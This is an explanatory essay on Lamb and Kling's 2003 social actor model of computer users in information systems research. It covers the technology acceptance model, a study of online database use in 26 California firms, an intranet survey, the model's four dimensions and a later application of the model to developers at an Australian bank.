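# Roberta Lamb and Rob Kling on treating computer users as social actors

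## The paper and the idea of the individual user that it opposed

*Reconceptualizing Users as Social Actors in Information Systems Research* (2003), by Roberta Lamb and Rob Kling, is an article in *MIS Quarterly*, a journal of information systems research, which studies how organizations build and use computer systems. Much of this research is based on the concept of "the user", an individual who evaluates a technology and decides whether to use it. Lamb and Kling proposed studying social actors instead, meaning members of organizations who use information and communication technologies (ICTs), such as computer systems, databases and networks, while working with and for other people, with some choice but under constraints. They developed the idea from a study of 26 California firms and presented it as a model with four dimensions.

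The concept of the user that Lamb and Kling wanted to replace is as old as the field. *Reconceptualizing users*, a more recent article in the *Journal of Information Technology*, traces it to the 1950s and finds it still in use, although what people do with computers has changed greatly since then. The associated approach, called the individual user view, explains people's use of technology by their own needs, beliefs, skills and preferences.

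### The authors and the paper's route to print

Kling came to the question through research on American local governments. In the 1970s, he and several colleagues set out to find how computerized information systems affected the nature of work, relations with clients and the distribution of power in these governments. Kling (2000), in *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change*, described how they began by looking for the impacts of computers and came to think that the organizations were shaping those impacts. In some cities, the city manager's office or a central finance department tightly controlled computing. In others, the police or the planning department ran its own systems with its own technical staff. Cities ended up with different systems partly because they distributed power differently, and the systems then tended to strengthen whichever groups had most control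 over them.

Kling promoted the name "social informatics" for research of this kind, which studies how people design and use ICTs in their institutional and cultural settings, and what the consequences are. Such research already existed, but it was scattered across the journals of several fields with different vocabularies, and a common name would make it easier to find. Lamb and Sawyer (2005), in *On extending social informatics from a rich legacy of networks*, put Kling's research and advocacy at the center of the social informatics movement.

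Lamb and Kling had both worked in information and computer science at the University of California, Irvine. While there, Kling complained in *Behind the Terminal* that systems analysts ignored the resources that make a computer system workable, from electricity and floor space to the skills of the people who use and maintain it. Kling later moved to Indiana University, whose Center for Social Informatics is now named after him. Lamb studied how people use commercial databases while at Irvine, then moved to the University of Hawaii.

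The article goes back to a workshop in Norman, Oklahoma, in May 2000, and then became working paper WP-02-11 of the Indiana center, under the title *From Users to Social Actors*. *MIS Quarterly* published the final version in June 2003 (volume 27, number 2, pages 197 to 235). The bibliography dblp lists it in a special issue on the organizational roles of information technology, introduced by Robert Zmud. The same issue carried an article by Izak Benbasat and Zmud on the "identity crisis" of information systems as a discipline, so Lamb and Kling were telling researchers in the field what to study at a time of open uncertainty about that question.

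The abstracts of the working paper and the article are nearly identical, but the published one drops a criticism. In the working paper, Lamb and Kling called the usual conceptualizations of the user "socially thin and somewhat pejorative", and the article keeps only "socially thin". It also adds that most people who use ICTs work with several applications, in various roles, to produce goods and services while dealing with a variety of other people. This is a better argument because researchers can check whether a word leaves out most of what people do at work, while it is hard to settle whether the word demeans anyone.

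### The technology acceptance model

The best-known version of the individual user view is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis presented in the same journal 14 years earlier. It addressed the problem that organizations bought computer systems their employees didn't use, and that nobody could reliably predict which systems people would accept. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, pointed out that most of the questionnaires then in use had not been validated, so no one knew how the answers related to actual use.

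The model starts from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far a person thinks that a system would help with the job. Perceived ease of use is how far the person thinks that using it would be free of effort. These beliefs shape an intention to use the system, and the intention leads to use. In a simplified form, with I for intention, U for usefulness and E for ease of use:

I = aU + bE

U = cE + other influences

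The weights a, b and c come from survey data. The second equation accounts for the fact that a system that is easier to use may also seem more useful. Ease of use therefore affects intention both directly, by b, and indirectly, by ac, for a total effect of b + ac. Even when b is close to zero, a clumsy interface can still lower intention by making the system seem less useful.

To measure the two beliefs, Davis wrote a set of statements for people to rate, pretested them, and tried them out in two studies with a total of 152 users and four application programs. He narrowed the set to six statements for each belief, with reliabilities of at least 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Reliability measures how consistently the answers to the six statements go together. Perceived ease of use correlated with current use at 0.45 in the first study and with future use at 0.59 in the second. Usefulness had a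 significantly stronger correlation with use in both. People are more willing to use an awkward program that does something they need than a pleasant one that doesn't. The regressions also suggested that ease of use affects use by making a program seem more useful, rather than directly, though correlations of this kind cannot establish which belief comes first.

In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw then followed people for 14 weeks. At the end, the correlation between intention and use was 0.63, and perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variance in intention. Ease of use had a small effect that faded over time. Attitude, meaning how much a person liked or disliked using the system, accounted for only part of the influence of these two beliefs. Subjective norms, meaning a person's sense of what other people expect, had no effect.

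Squaring 0.63 gives about 0.40, so intention accounted for about 40% of the differences in use. If usefulness affects use only through intention, it accounts for at least half of that 40%, or roughly a fifth of the differences. That is a lot for six statements on a questionnaire, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The 0.63 is also a figure for the end of the period, when people already knew the system. Intention and use were closely related by then, but that is easier to achieve than an accurate forecast before anyone has started.

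Self-reported use was also a concern. People who call a program useful may overstate how often they open it, which would inflate any correlation between reported usefulness and reported use. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, a later test with an electronic mail system, measured actual use instead of relying on self-reports.

The twelve statements appeal to managers and designers because they cost almost nothing to administer and can be used for a spreadsheet or a mail program alike, so a firm can compare systems or track one over time. The answers also suggest what to change. Low scores for ease of use indicate a need for a better interface or more training, while low scores for usefulness suggest that the system does the wrong things or that nobody has shown employees what it does. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw offered their results as a help in evaluating systems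 and deciding how to intervene when computers are underused. An account of the industry, its professional norms and the firm's history may be truer, but it is much harder to act on quickly.

The finding on subjective norms gives the individual user view further support. Other people's expectations made no difference in the study, so a defender of the view could fairly say that social influence had been tested and found to have no effect. But the study measured only what individuals believed others wanted of them, not who assigned their work, whom they answered to or what their profession required. And in any survey of people who share a workplace, whatever they all have in common cannot explain why they differ, however much it governs what they all do.

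Despite all this, researchers were still building on the model in 2003. In the issue of *MIS Quarterly* just before Lamb and Kling's, David Gefen, Elena Karahanna and Detmar Straub combined it with trust to explain online shopping.

### Research on people looking for information

Lamb and Kling opposed more than one model of the user. In their abstract, they refer to user-centered information studies, which examine how people choose and search sources of information. Lamb had surveyed this literature in the mid-1990s in *Using Online Information Resources*, focusing on online information services, which sold modem access to searchable databases of news, law, science and business data. She described the dominant outlook as rationalist: researchers assumed that individuals would naturally want to run their own searches, so they concentrated on making access quick and easy.

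This work produced results. One study of oceanographers found some positive correlation between access to a computer network and scientific productivity. Ray Larson noticed that people gave up when a first query returned nothing relevant, so he grouped and ranked the contents of a database to give them less to sort through. Mary Culnan divided access into finding a terminal, mastering the query language, and getting the information displayed. She found that access to a terminal and access to the information system were independent, so having a terminal within reach did not necessarily lead to use. People who had worked with a resource came to see it as more accessible and potentially more useful. That finding complicates the technology acceptance model, because it makes these beliefs partly a result of use as well as a cause of it.

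Other findings in Lamb's survey were harder to reconcile with the idea of a user working alone. Experiments with students suggested that anyone could search a database effectively, given the right interface. But the only researcher to report on searching in its ordinary setting was surprised that few references from the online searches ended up in the students' bibliographies. At DIALOG, one of the largest services, intermediaries such as librarians, who searched on behalf of other people, accounted for 80% of use in 1987. Some researchers tried to separate these intermediaries from the "end-users" but gave up, because everyone they observed passed results on to colleagues, whether or not they were asked. If one person needs the information, another runs the search and a third acts on the results, it is not obvious whose beliefs about usefulness a questionnaire should record.

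### "Socially thin"

Lamb and Kling granted that the individual studies had in many ways improved the understanding of "how a good information resource fits the people who use it". They called approaches based on an individualistic concept of the user limited rather than false, so their criticism is compatible with Davis's correlations.

They complained that the user in these studies is "socially thin", with preferences, skills and a task, but hardly any colleagues, clients or obligations. The people being studied, they wrote, are not primarily users of ICTs. They use the technology in the course of doing a job. Lamb and Kling argued that a concept that leaves this out limits what researchers can understand about how people select, manipulate, communicate and exchange information in complex social settings. Bruce Rowlands, who later applied the model to software developers in a bank, drew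 a similar contrast in *A social actor understanding of the institutional structures at play* (2009) between the thin user, who is passive and technically focused, and the social actor, who acts with information technology in a social setting.

An example from Kling's earlier paper, *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?* (1999), illustrates the complaint. In 1989 the consulting firm Price Waterhouse bought 10,000 copies of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents, messages and discussions. According to Kling, the vice president in charge thought the program was so powerful that staff would adopt it without persuasion. The firm's technical staff adopted it readily, and so did its tax consultants in Washington, who used it to send advice to other offices. The junior consultants, for whom the firm had mainly bought it, hardly used it.

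Their reasons came mostly from the firm's employment and billing practices, not from the software. Firms of this type reviewed junior consultants every two years and, in the early rounds, dismissed about half of them each time. Junior consultants needed billable hours to keep their jobs. Learning Notes took 20 to 30 hours, and the firm had provided no account to charge them to. At about $150 an hour, a junior consultant would have had to find a client willing to pay $3,000 to $4,500 for the lessons. The partners, whose jobs were secure, were freer to experiment, and they made modest use of the program.

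The technology acceptance model might have predicted this outcome quite well. The junior consultants would presumably have rated Notes low for usefulness, and they did not use it. But a manager who had only those ratings might well have ordered a better interface or a livelier demonstration, when the obstacle was how the firm billed and promoted its staff. Giving the consultants an account to charge their training to might have changed their ratings without any change to the software.

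## What 26 California firms showed about going online

Price Waterhouse's junior consultants avoided Lotus Notes because of how their own firm billed and promoted people. Lamb's research in California also looked at influences from outside the firm. She asked why some companies searched commercial databases constantly while others in the same line of business hardly did, and she found much of the answer in their dealings with regulators, clients and partners. *Informational environments* (Lamb, King and Kling, 2003), published in the same year as the article on social actors, gives the full account.

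### Forecasts that were too high

The research began with a puzzle about forecasts. In 1981 Business Week reported that hundreds of companies were planning home information services and were confident of a big business by 1990. They planned to use videotex, which sent text and simple pictures over a telephone line to a television set or computer. By the mid-1980s these companies had lost at least $100 million and closed their services, according to *The Videotex Debacle* (1994), an insider's account in the American Journalism Review.

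The insider had been managing editor of Gateway, a service of the newspaper company Times Mirror. Gateway began with a free trial in 300 California households, which showed that people would use such a service without paying but gave little idea of what they would pay for. Once Times Mirror began charging, about 60% of subscribers left every month. The company closed Gateway in mid-1986. A few months earlier, Knight Ridder had closed its own service, Viewtron, after spending more than $50 million (Poynter, 2003).

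Some of the forecasts were reasonable apart from the date. One study predicted that electronic retailing would be worth $50 billion to $60 billion by the mid-1990s. Americans did come to spend $70 billion a year online, but not until almost 20 years after Viewtron launched in 1983. The Pew Research Center recounted another report, which predicted that videotex and similar services would be fairly widespread by 1998. About a quarter of Americans were online that year, using the Internet rather than videotex.

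The plain-text services that sold databases to firms lasted longer than videotex, but their use also fell short of expectations. Most explanations attributed this to individual users. Jon Kaye, one of the writers Lamb had surveyed, thought that people did not yet understand the value of information as a strategic tool. Nicholas and Erbach watched people search four services and found that prices, download speeds and the services themselves differed so much that one person could hardly know even a few of them well. Either explanation might account for low use overall, but not for why one law firm searched constantly and another, whose lawyers had similar training, did not.

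### How Lamb chose the firms

An earlier plan for the study would have made that difference hard to explain. In *Online Information Resource Mediation of Interorganizational Relationships* (1995), Lamb and Kling intended to visit six law firms and seven biotech companies, all from the top two tiers of customers by revenue at the database service DIALOG. They would have learned how successful users worked but, without non-users for comparison, not what set them apart. Even if every heavy user had employed a librarian, for instance, the non-users might have employed one too.

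The final study ran from October 1995 to March 1997 and covered 26 firms. According to Lamb and Poster's *Transitioning Toward an Internet Culture*, these included non-users and regular users, large and small firms, and rich and poorly financed ones. Lamb also added a third industry, real estate, to law and biotech. She based this choice on the work of the sociologist Richard Scott, who sorted industries by the strength of two kinds of pressure on them. Technical pressure rewards organizations for producing goods or services efficiently. Institutional pressure rewards them for following rules, such as drug regulation or professional norms. Law and biotech were both under strong institutional pressure, and biotech was also under strong technical pressure. Lamb explained in *Inside Out, Outside In* (1998) that both kinds of pressure were weak in real estate. Without it, the study would have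 compared only industries in which firms had strong reasons to keep records and look things up.

All the firms were in Orange County or the San Francisco Bay Area, where all three industries were well established. The researchers interviewed 48 people about online services, printed sources and personal contacts, holding one to four interviews at each firm. People kept bringing up outside organizations when they talked about information. They often linked a change in how they gathered it to a change in a relationship with one of these organizations.

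The researchers also obtained usage data from DIALOG, which had recently taken the name Knight-Ridder, so they did not have to rely entirely on what people said about their own habits. They coded the material at several levels, which let them compare one person's searching with the firm's outside relationships and the pressures on its industry.

### Five influences on use

Lamb and colleagues found three patterns of use, which they called intensive, sufficient and minimalist. "Sufficient" is a useful category because a vendor would probably have thought these firms underused its product. Five influences helped explain which pattern a firm followed, and most of them came from its dealings with other organizations.

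Complying with regulations increases a firm's use of online information. Before a biotech company asks the Food and Drug Administration to approve a new drug, it must show that the physicians in its clinical trials are competent, so it collects their educational records, certifications and journal articles. Lamb found that firms in close contact with federal regulators gathered more data overall than firms that dealt with them less.

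Profiling and packaging also increase the use of online information. Profiling means assembling information about a person, company or market to judge what to expect from it, and packaging means preparing such information for a client. Lamb and Poster described a law librarian whose colleagues were at a trial in another part of the state. Each afternoon these colleagues told the librarian which witnesses the other side would call the next day, and the librarian looked the witnesses up and faxed the results that evening. Another firm kept a database of judges, with notes on its own attorneys' experience in their courtrooms.

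Databases also allowed firms to investigate others discreetly. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports, told companies about any inquiries into their records, so lawyers who wanted to check a potential client without alerting it used other sources. Real estate was lightly regulated, but brokers still needed a lot of information because profiles of properties and markets were part of what they sold.

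Customers' expectations can raise or lower a firm's use of online information. In Lamb's example, a law firm that serves high-tech manufacturers in Silicon Valley has more reason to exchange information online than one that serves health clubs in Hollywood. A broker selling an office building to a pension fund manager needs a large volume of data to present it as a good investment, but needs much less if the buyer is a local telemarketing company that plans to move in.

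Load shifting means leaving the work of gathering information to another organization. It lowers online use at the firm that gives up the work and can raise it at the organization that takes the work on.

Shared industry infrastructure includes public law libraries and the multiple listing services where real estate brokers pool information on properties for sale. It makes information easier to get but gives firms less reason to pay for commercial database searches. A broker who consults a listing service every day might look like a non-user in a database vendor's records.

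### When another firm does the searching

Load shifting helps explain why some biotech companies searched more than others. Two companies might employ similar scientists and work on similar drugs, but if one files with the drug regulator itself, it has to document its trials and has strong reasons to search. If the other hands its trials to a partner, the partner takes over much of this work, and the company can manage with far less searching.

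Staff at the second company might well rate the databases as less useful but, as with Lotus Notes, this would be because of the firm's arrangements rather than the software. If the partnership ended and the company had to file for itself, the same staff should use the same databases more.

The small law firm that the researchers called "LeanLaw" also reduced its information costs, by using a neighbor's library. Its lawyers could consult legal sources without buying them. If 40 of a city's 100 small law firms did the same, a vendor who assumed that every firm needed a subscription might forecast 100 customers and find at most 60, although all 100 firms had the information they needed.

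This explains some of the disappointment with online services for firms, but not the failure of videotex, which was mainly a household product. According to AJR, Gateway's subscribers disliked the price, the unreliable computer system and having their telephones tied up.

### How much 26 firms can show

Online use varied as much within industries as between them. If knowing that a firm practices law is little help in predicting how much it searches, then the pressures on law firms in general cannot be the main explanation. The result fits better with Lamb's emphasis on clients and partners, which differ from one law firm to the next. But law firms also differ in many other ways, including size and budget, and the individual user view would point to differences in how much senior partners like computers.

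The sample was also small. The 26 firms covered three industries and two regions, an average of about four firms per combination, and fewer than two for each of the three patterns of use within a combination. Five influences affect use, some raising it and others lowering it. With so many influences and so few firms, one could explain almost any level of use after the fact. A stricter test would predict each firm's level of use from its clients, partners and regulators before looking at the usage data.

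The researchers interviewed an average of fewer than two people per firm. That is probably enough to learn whether a company files its own drug applications, but not the habits of everyone who works there. The usage data helped, although they came from a single vendor, Knight-Ridder. Law firms also had LEXIS and Westlaw, which were made for them, so a lawyer could search often without appearing in Knight-Ridder's records.

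The study also did not follow the firms over time, so the researchers had to rely on people's memories of what had changed and when. Some law firms and brokerages advertised their ability to search online, which may have attracted demanding clients. In that case, online searching would have led to the client relationships, rather than the other way around.

Lamb also acknowledged that it was only by chance that she had contacted firms that dealt with each other. In most cases of load shifting, she would therefore have heard from only one side and could not have checked how much searching the partner did. For her next study, she planned to interview the organizations on both sides of each relationship.

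One well-documented case like LeanLaw is enough to show that a firm can use online services very little and still be well informed. But 26 firms can't show how common such arrangements were, or how much of the gap between forecast and actual use they explain.

### The intranet survey

Lamb began the next study in March 1998, in Cleveland and Chicago. It concerned intranets, private networks that use Internet technology within an organization. Commentators were complaining that firms underused intranets, much as vendors had complained about online services. Intranets were also a harder test of her ideas because they mainly serve a firm's own staff. Online databases contain information about the outside world, so the effect of outside relationships on their use is not very surprising.

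Outsiders also influenced how firms used intranets. Lamb and Davidson reported in *The New Computing Archipelago* that Boeing, Ford and GM had pushed their suppliers to meet quality standards and to use intranets to do so. At an aerospace plant, the quality control manager explained that the intranet recorded who had approved each document. The record didn't help employees, who saw only approved versions, but it was useful when customers or auditors visited. An international law firm built a sample site for sharing documents with clients, partly to impress a technology company it hoped to represent.

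However, when Lamb asked people which part of the intranet they used most, they often named the telephone directory, which connects colleagues. Relationships outside the firm seem to better explain why firms built certain intranets than what employees opened every day.

The study included a survey of 333 firms, and 78% (about 260) responded. Among respondents, 43 of 53 health care firms (81%) had an intranet or were planning one, compared with 19 of 52 restaurants (37%). Lamb had predicted this difference, at least implicitly, in a 1998 paper with a chart that placed general hospitals under strong technical and institutional pressure and restaurants under weak pressure of both kinds.

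The difference of 45 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error for random samples of this size is about 17 points either way. The firms that did not respond are also unlikely to explain the difference. If the response rate was 78% in both industries, there were about 15 such firms in each. Even if none of the missing health care firms had or planned an intranet and all of the missing restaurant firms did, health care would still be ahead, by 63% to 51%.

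A bigger difficulty is that Lamb surveyed the industries in different years while intranets were spreading quickly, so industries surveyed later had more time to adopt them. The interim account by Lamb and Davidson covers only manufacturing and law, so these two probably look less advanced than they would have in a survey of all five at once.

How survey timing affected the 45-point difference between health care and restaurants depends on which industry Lamb surveyed first. Lamb and Poster list restaurants last. If Lamb surveyed the industries in that order, restaurants had extra time to go online and were still behind, so the real difference was larger than 45 points. If she surveyed restaurants first, the passage of time explains some of the difference.

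Statistics Canada avoided this problem by asking every industry about the same year. In *Information and Communications Technologies and Electronic Commerce in Canadian Industry*, Bakker (2000) reported that 46.2% of private enterprises in health care and social assistance used the Internet in 1999, compared with 32.0% in accommodation and food services. Among public health care and social assistance institutions, the share was 92.8%. These figures are for Canada and measure Internet use instead of intranet use, but health care was again ahead.

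Other Canadian results fit Lamb's account less well. The two private sectors differed by only 14 points. Real estate, rental and leasing, at 46.3%, was level with private health care, although Lamb had chosen real estate as an industry under little pressure of either kind. Bakker also found that the firms using the Internet were mostly large. Size may explain part of the American result too, since a hospital with hundreds of employees has more use for an internal network than a restaurant with 20, whatever regulators require.

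The American percentages also combine firms that had an intranet with firms that were only planning one. Lamb studied what firms actually did because expectations about online services had been so unreliable. Her site visits are better evidence of what firms did than the survey is.

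## The social actor model and its four dimensions

Lamb and Kling used the California study to build a general account of the people other researchers called users. In their account, people at work use ICTs because they have to deal with someone else, such as a regulator, a client or a colleague in another department. These dealings affect what information people need, in what form and when.

### Who counts as a social actor

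Lamb and Kling's social actor has some choice, but the actor's relationships and surroundings both limit and enable what the actor can do. In their definition, Rowlands and Kautz (2010, *Combining the User as Social Actor Model, Institutional Theory*) describe a social actor's interactions as "simultaneously enabled and constrained". For example, drug regulation restricts what a biotech company can do but also gives a company that complies the right to sell its drug.

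A social actor can also be a group. Rowlands (2007), in *Power and Authority Over Systems Developers by the Business Client*, counted project teams, an IT department and a whole bank as social actors, alongside individual software developers. This is convenient for a study of firms, but an explanation that works for a company may not work for an individual user, who, unlike the company, can get frustrated with a clumsy interface.

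Lamb later wrote that the term "social actor" combines people's interactions, their information environments and their technologies. Rowlands took this combination as his unit of analysis. It keeps researchers from studying a person in isolation, but it also makes it harder to say that the environment caused what the person did, because the environment is part of what they are studying.

### Choices within institutions

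The theory behind the model comes largely from W. Richard Scott, whose classification of industries Lamb had used to choose her firms. For Scott, institutions are lasting rules, formal or taken for granted, that shape behavior. He distinguished three "pillars" that support them. The regulative pillar consists of rules that someone monitors and enforces, the normative pillar of people's sense of what is proper in their role, and the cultural-cognitive pillar of shared beliefs that people rarely notice.

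All three can support the same practice. A biotech company might keep careful records of its clinical trials because a regulator could otherwise reject its application, because its scientists think good researchers keep records, and because nobody there has imagined running a trial without them.

Scott also described the "carriers" that transmit institutions: symbols, lines of authority, routines and artifacts. Software can be such an artifact. An electronic form with a required field for a physician's certifications imposes a rule even on employees who have never read it.

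Institutional theory mostly concerns organizations and industries. Based on Lamb and Kling's model, Rowlands and Kautz added individuals to the bottom of Scott's list of levels, which runs from the world system down to departments within an organization. Institutional theory in turn helps the model explain why people with different skills and tastes often do much the same thing when they hold the same position.

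Lamb and Kling also drew on other alternatives to the individual user view. Lamb, Sawyer and Kling reviewed several of them in *A Social Informatics Perspective on Socio-Technical Networks* (2000), while the article was in preparation. Researchers in the tradition of the Tavistock Institute studied how people work with technologies and tried to design more humane workplaces. Others, in the social shaping of technology tradition, examined how social arrangements affected inventions such as the bicycle and Bakelite, an early plastic. Neither tradition was specifically about ICTs, and both began by studying settings more local than the global networks of 2000.

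The review also covered two sociologists who wrote about networks. Bruno Latour's actor-network theory gives technologies the same status as human actors. Lamb and Kling were then working from Manuel Castells's theory of the "network society", and the review cites their article as forthcoming, under the title *Socially Rich Interaction Through Information and Communication Technology*. By 2003 they called their concept of the social actor "institutionalist". Its actors are people and organizations, which makes it closer to Scott's work than to Latour's.

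### A librarian before a drug filing

The social actor model is a table of four dimensions, each with four typical behaviors. According to Lamb, affiliations and environments relate people to their organization and its industry, while interactions and identities relate them to other people and to the technologies they use to deal with those people. Rowlands and Kautz matched ten of the sixteen behaviors to events at an Australian bank: two for affiliations, one for environments, four for interactions and three for identities.

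Suppose a librarian at a biotech company runs about 10 database searches in an ordinary week, but 300 in the week before the company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of a new drug. The librarian and the numbers are hypothetical, but the task, profiling the physicians in the company's clinical trials, is a real one that Lamb and Poster described.

A researcher using the technology acceptance model would ask the librarian to rate the databases for usefulness and ease of use. Suppose the librarian gives them 6 out of 7 for usefulness and 4 out of 7 for ease of use, both in March and in the week before the filing in June. In the simplified form of the model, intention is aU + bE, so the prediction is 6a + 4b both times, even though the number of searches rises thirtyfold.

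A defender of the technology acceptance model could fairly reply that the librarian should rate the databases as more useful in June, because perceived usefulness is about help with the job and the job has changed. A well-timed questionnaire might detect the increase, but the researcher would still have to look elsewhere to find out why the job changed.

### Affiliations

Affiliations are the relationships, inside and outside the firm, that people create and maintain through their everyday work. In their table of behaviors, Lamb and Kling describe these relationships as "multilevel, multivalent, multi-network". A relationship can connect individuals, groups or whole organizations, have more than one meaning, and belong to several networks at once. For example, the librarian's company might depend on a physician for trial data now and hope the physician will prescribe the drug later.

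People's ways of interacting also spread within and between organizations when relationships change. Lamb and Poster found something similar in law firms. Relationships with clients had been based on loyalty and trust, but efficiency and service were becoming more important. As this happened, lawyers began to profile existing and potential clients routinely and increasingly gathered data on other firms' clients.

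A researcher studying the librarian's affiliations would find out who asks for the searches, who receives the results and which outside organizations the work depends on. The researcher would then ask what happened when one of these relationships began or ended, as when load shifting moves most of the 300 searches from the librarian to a partner company.

### Environments

Environments are the regulations, settled practices and industry conditions that limit what an organization and its members do. Rowlands and Kautz used one behavior from this dimension, that environments exert technical and institutional pressures on firms and the people in them. According to Rowlands, Lamb's examples include laws, professional codes of ethics, industry-wide practices and quality management imposed by regulators.

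In the librarian's case, the FDA's requirements explain why anyone has to search for the physicians' records. The environment may also help explain why the searches come so late. Lamb and Poster observed that profiles have a "shelf life" and need continual updating, so a profile compiled a year before the filing could miss a physician's recent articles.

But poor planning could produce the same last-minute rush. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by comparing several companies that file under the same rules. If the well-organized ones also do most of their searching in the final weeks, poor planning is unlikely to be the main reason. Interviews at a single company would be less informative, since everyone there faces the same regulator and deadline.

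Environments and affiliations overlap. Rowlands described an organization's environment as shaped by its affiliations with suppliers, customers, government agencies and others, so the FDA could belong under either heading. One workable solution is to put the agency's requirements for all applicants under environments, and a particular company's contacts with the agency under affiliations. In the California study, closer contact with regulators was associated with more data gathering, which suggests that the distinction is worth making.

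### Interactions

The interactions dimension covers the information, resources and media that people use to deal with others on the organization's behalf. Rowlands reprinted all four of its behaviors.

The first is that people try to communicate in legitimate ways, meaning ways the other side will accept. The physician profiles for the FDA, for example, drew on formal records and publications rather than on colleagues' praise, though such praise may be true.

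People also develop interactions that make information "actionable", or ready for someone to act on. Rowlands explained that the members of a network often have conflicting aims, which pressures them to present information in an acceptable, standard format. The results of 300 searches would be of little use to a reviewer at the FDA, so the librarian has to turn them into a profile of each physician that the reviewer can check against the requirements.

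In the third behavior, people adapt information and use it in their dealings with others, so that ICTs become part of the interaction. The librarian might take a list of articles from one database and a certification from another, remove whatever is irrelevant, and send the rest to the staff preparing the application. Counting the librarian's searches would leave out most of this work.

Finally, people perform specialized actions on behalf of the organization. The librarian probably has no personal interest in the physicians' articles. The databases are useful to the librarian because the company needs the profiles.

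A researcher studying interactions would therefore want to see the profiles, earlier drafts and accompanying messages. These would show what the librarian added or left out, and whether a reviewer or colleague had sent something back.

The wording of the behaviors leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Rowlands first matched the one about adapting information to the bank's developers tailoring their official method for building software. In the later paper with Kautz, he matched it to the bank's business clients preventing developers from overhauling that method. Both may well have happened, but because the category fits both, a researcher can't use it to predict which to expect.

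### Identities

Identities cover how people and organizations present themselves and how others profile them. Lamb and Poster, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, called the first avowed identity and the second ascribed identity, and the two are rarely the same.

A physician's résumé presents an avowed identity, while the librarian's profile of the physician presents an ascribed one, even if it draws on the same résumé. The profile is also narrower, because the company needs to know whether the physician can produce reliable trial data, not whether patients like the physician. Lamb and Poster also distinguished profiles, which are used to predict behavior, from documentation, which records what someone has already done.

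This dimension includes the way ICT use forms part of a social actor's identity. Lamb and Poster described an organization that automatically built profiles of its employees' expertise from the documents they had produced. Its IT director suggested also using logs of their Web use. An employee who read a lot about data mining might then appear as someone to consult on the subject, whether or not the employee claimed to know anything about it.

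Lamb and Kling also wrote that electronic networks heighten people's multiple identities as experts or novices. The librarian could be the company's best searcher and still have to ask a scientist whether an article is relevant to the trial.

Third, people use ICTs to construct identities, legitimize their roles and control how others see them. A complete set of profiles could make the company look careful to the FDA and make the librarian look indispensable to management. The librarian might therefore run more searches than the application requires.

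Here, a researcher could compare how people describe themselves with the profiles that others compile, then ask who relies on each version. For the librarian, the researcher might compare a job description with what colleagues say they go to the library for.

### How much choice people have

If regulators, partners, professional norms and other people's profiles explain so much, the librarian may seem to decide little. The cultural-cognitive pillar makes this objection especially serious, because people who can't imagine an alternative to a practice are hardly choosing it. Rowlands and Kautz themselves found institutional theory more useful for describing pressures than for explaining how individuals respond to them.

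As Rowlands recounts it, Lamb and Kling argue that institutions provide a frame within which people make constrained choices about technology. The librarian cannot waive the FDA's requirements, but can choose which databases to search and when to stop, and can warn management in April that June will be impossible. Rowlands saw similar choices among the bank's developers, who skipped steps of the official method that they considered excessive. He concluded that the balance between choice and constraint depends on the context.

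Lamb and Poster also found people making deliberate choices. Their interviewees knew that others would profile their firms and prepared public information with this in mind. At one firm, researchers avoided another company's website before a merger announcement, in case someone there was watching the visitor logs.

Another of their cases is harder to classify because it can count as evidence of either choice or constraint. An attorney at an international law firm proposed a secure website for exchanging documents across the Atlantic. The firm's European attorneys thought this was reckless and blocked it, although by the first attorney's estimate the client spent about twice as much on shipping documents. The European attorneys made a choice when they rejected a system that a colleague wanted, but professional norms would also lead one to expect lawyers to worry about keeping a client's documents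 secure.

Comparing people who face the same constraints would help. Suppose two librarians work for similar companies, with the same regulator, similar partners and the same filing date. If one searches steadily all year and the other leaves everything to the last week, their institutions cannot explain the difference, but their skills, habits or opinions of the databases might. Davis's questionnaire was designed to measure such opinions.

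## How later researchers applied, tested and disputed the model

Lamb and Kling's article won the *MIS Quarterly* award for the best paper of 2003, and Rowlands gave the award as one reason for trying the model. In 2010 Rowlands and Kautz wrote that very few researchers had used the model in empirical work. The exceptions they named were Rowlands's own papers and one by Ferneley and Light (2008), *Unpacking user relations in an emerging ubiquitous computing environment*. Lamb returned to the concept in a 2006 conference paper, *Alternative Paths Toward a Social Actor Concept*, where, according to Rowlands, she described how institutional theory supports it.

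Some researchers have applied the model in settings very different from law firms and biotech companies. A list published by the University of Hawaii (2026) includes a dissertation on managing marine resources. Its author used the social actor model to understand the people involved, actor-network theory to explain the network among them, and research on social movements to analyze large-scale change. A general account of people at work should apply in many settings, but a framework that fits both drug filings and marine management may be too vague for either case to prove it wrong.

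### Software developers at a bank

Rowlands studied how systems developers at a large Australian bank worked with its development method, an official procedure that set out the documents, meetings and approvals each project needed. He held 30 interviews in the bank's IT department, counting project managers and the chief information officer as developers. In this study the developers were the users and the method was the technology, whereas in most research the user is an office worker who receives a finished system.

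Applying the model to a method used by developers at a bank was a stretch, and Rowlands had to decide whether a method counts as a technology. He concluded that it does, since it combines tasks, techniques, knowledge and tools, and since developers work around it much as office workers work around their software. He also treated the method as an institution, because the bank had used it for so long that developers took it for granted. In the biotech example, a researcher can ask how drug regulation affects the use of a database, but at the bank the method was both the rules and the technology, so it is harder to say that one influenced the other.

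Lamb and Kling had suggested using the model to write interview questions, but Rowlands applied it only after the interviews, to transcripts he had already read several times. For each of the sixteen behaviors, he looked for something at the bank that seemed to match and gave it a code. For instance, he matched making information "actionable" to writing specifications that the client had to approve. He then marked and counted the passages that fitted each code in all 30 interviews, and wrote an account of the bank from the results. Passages about interactions were by far the most common, as one would expect when people describe their working day.

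The client in this account is the bank department that orders and pays for a system. Clients had to sign off each stage of a project before it could continue. A project manager explained that the developers got no money for the next phase until they had delivered what the method required for the current one. A senior analyst complained that sign-off also fixed the budget and the list of features. Teams then tried to deliver every feature at 80% quality, when the analyst would have preferred 80% of the features at full quality. In the last months of a project, people worked long hours and made mistakes, which caused further problems.

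Rowlands (2008), in *An Institutional Account of Systems Developers as Social Actors*, concluded that clients had nearly complete control over development and that developers played a submissive role, despite talk of the two sides working in unison. Developers did skip some steps, but mainly to save time on small, routine projects. His conclusion went against an older view, which he attributed to Markus and Bjørn-Andersen, that developers have power over the people they build systems for.

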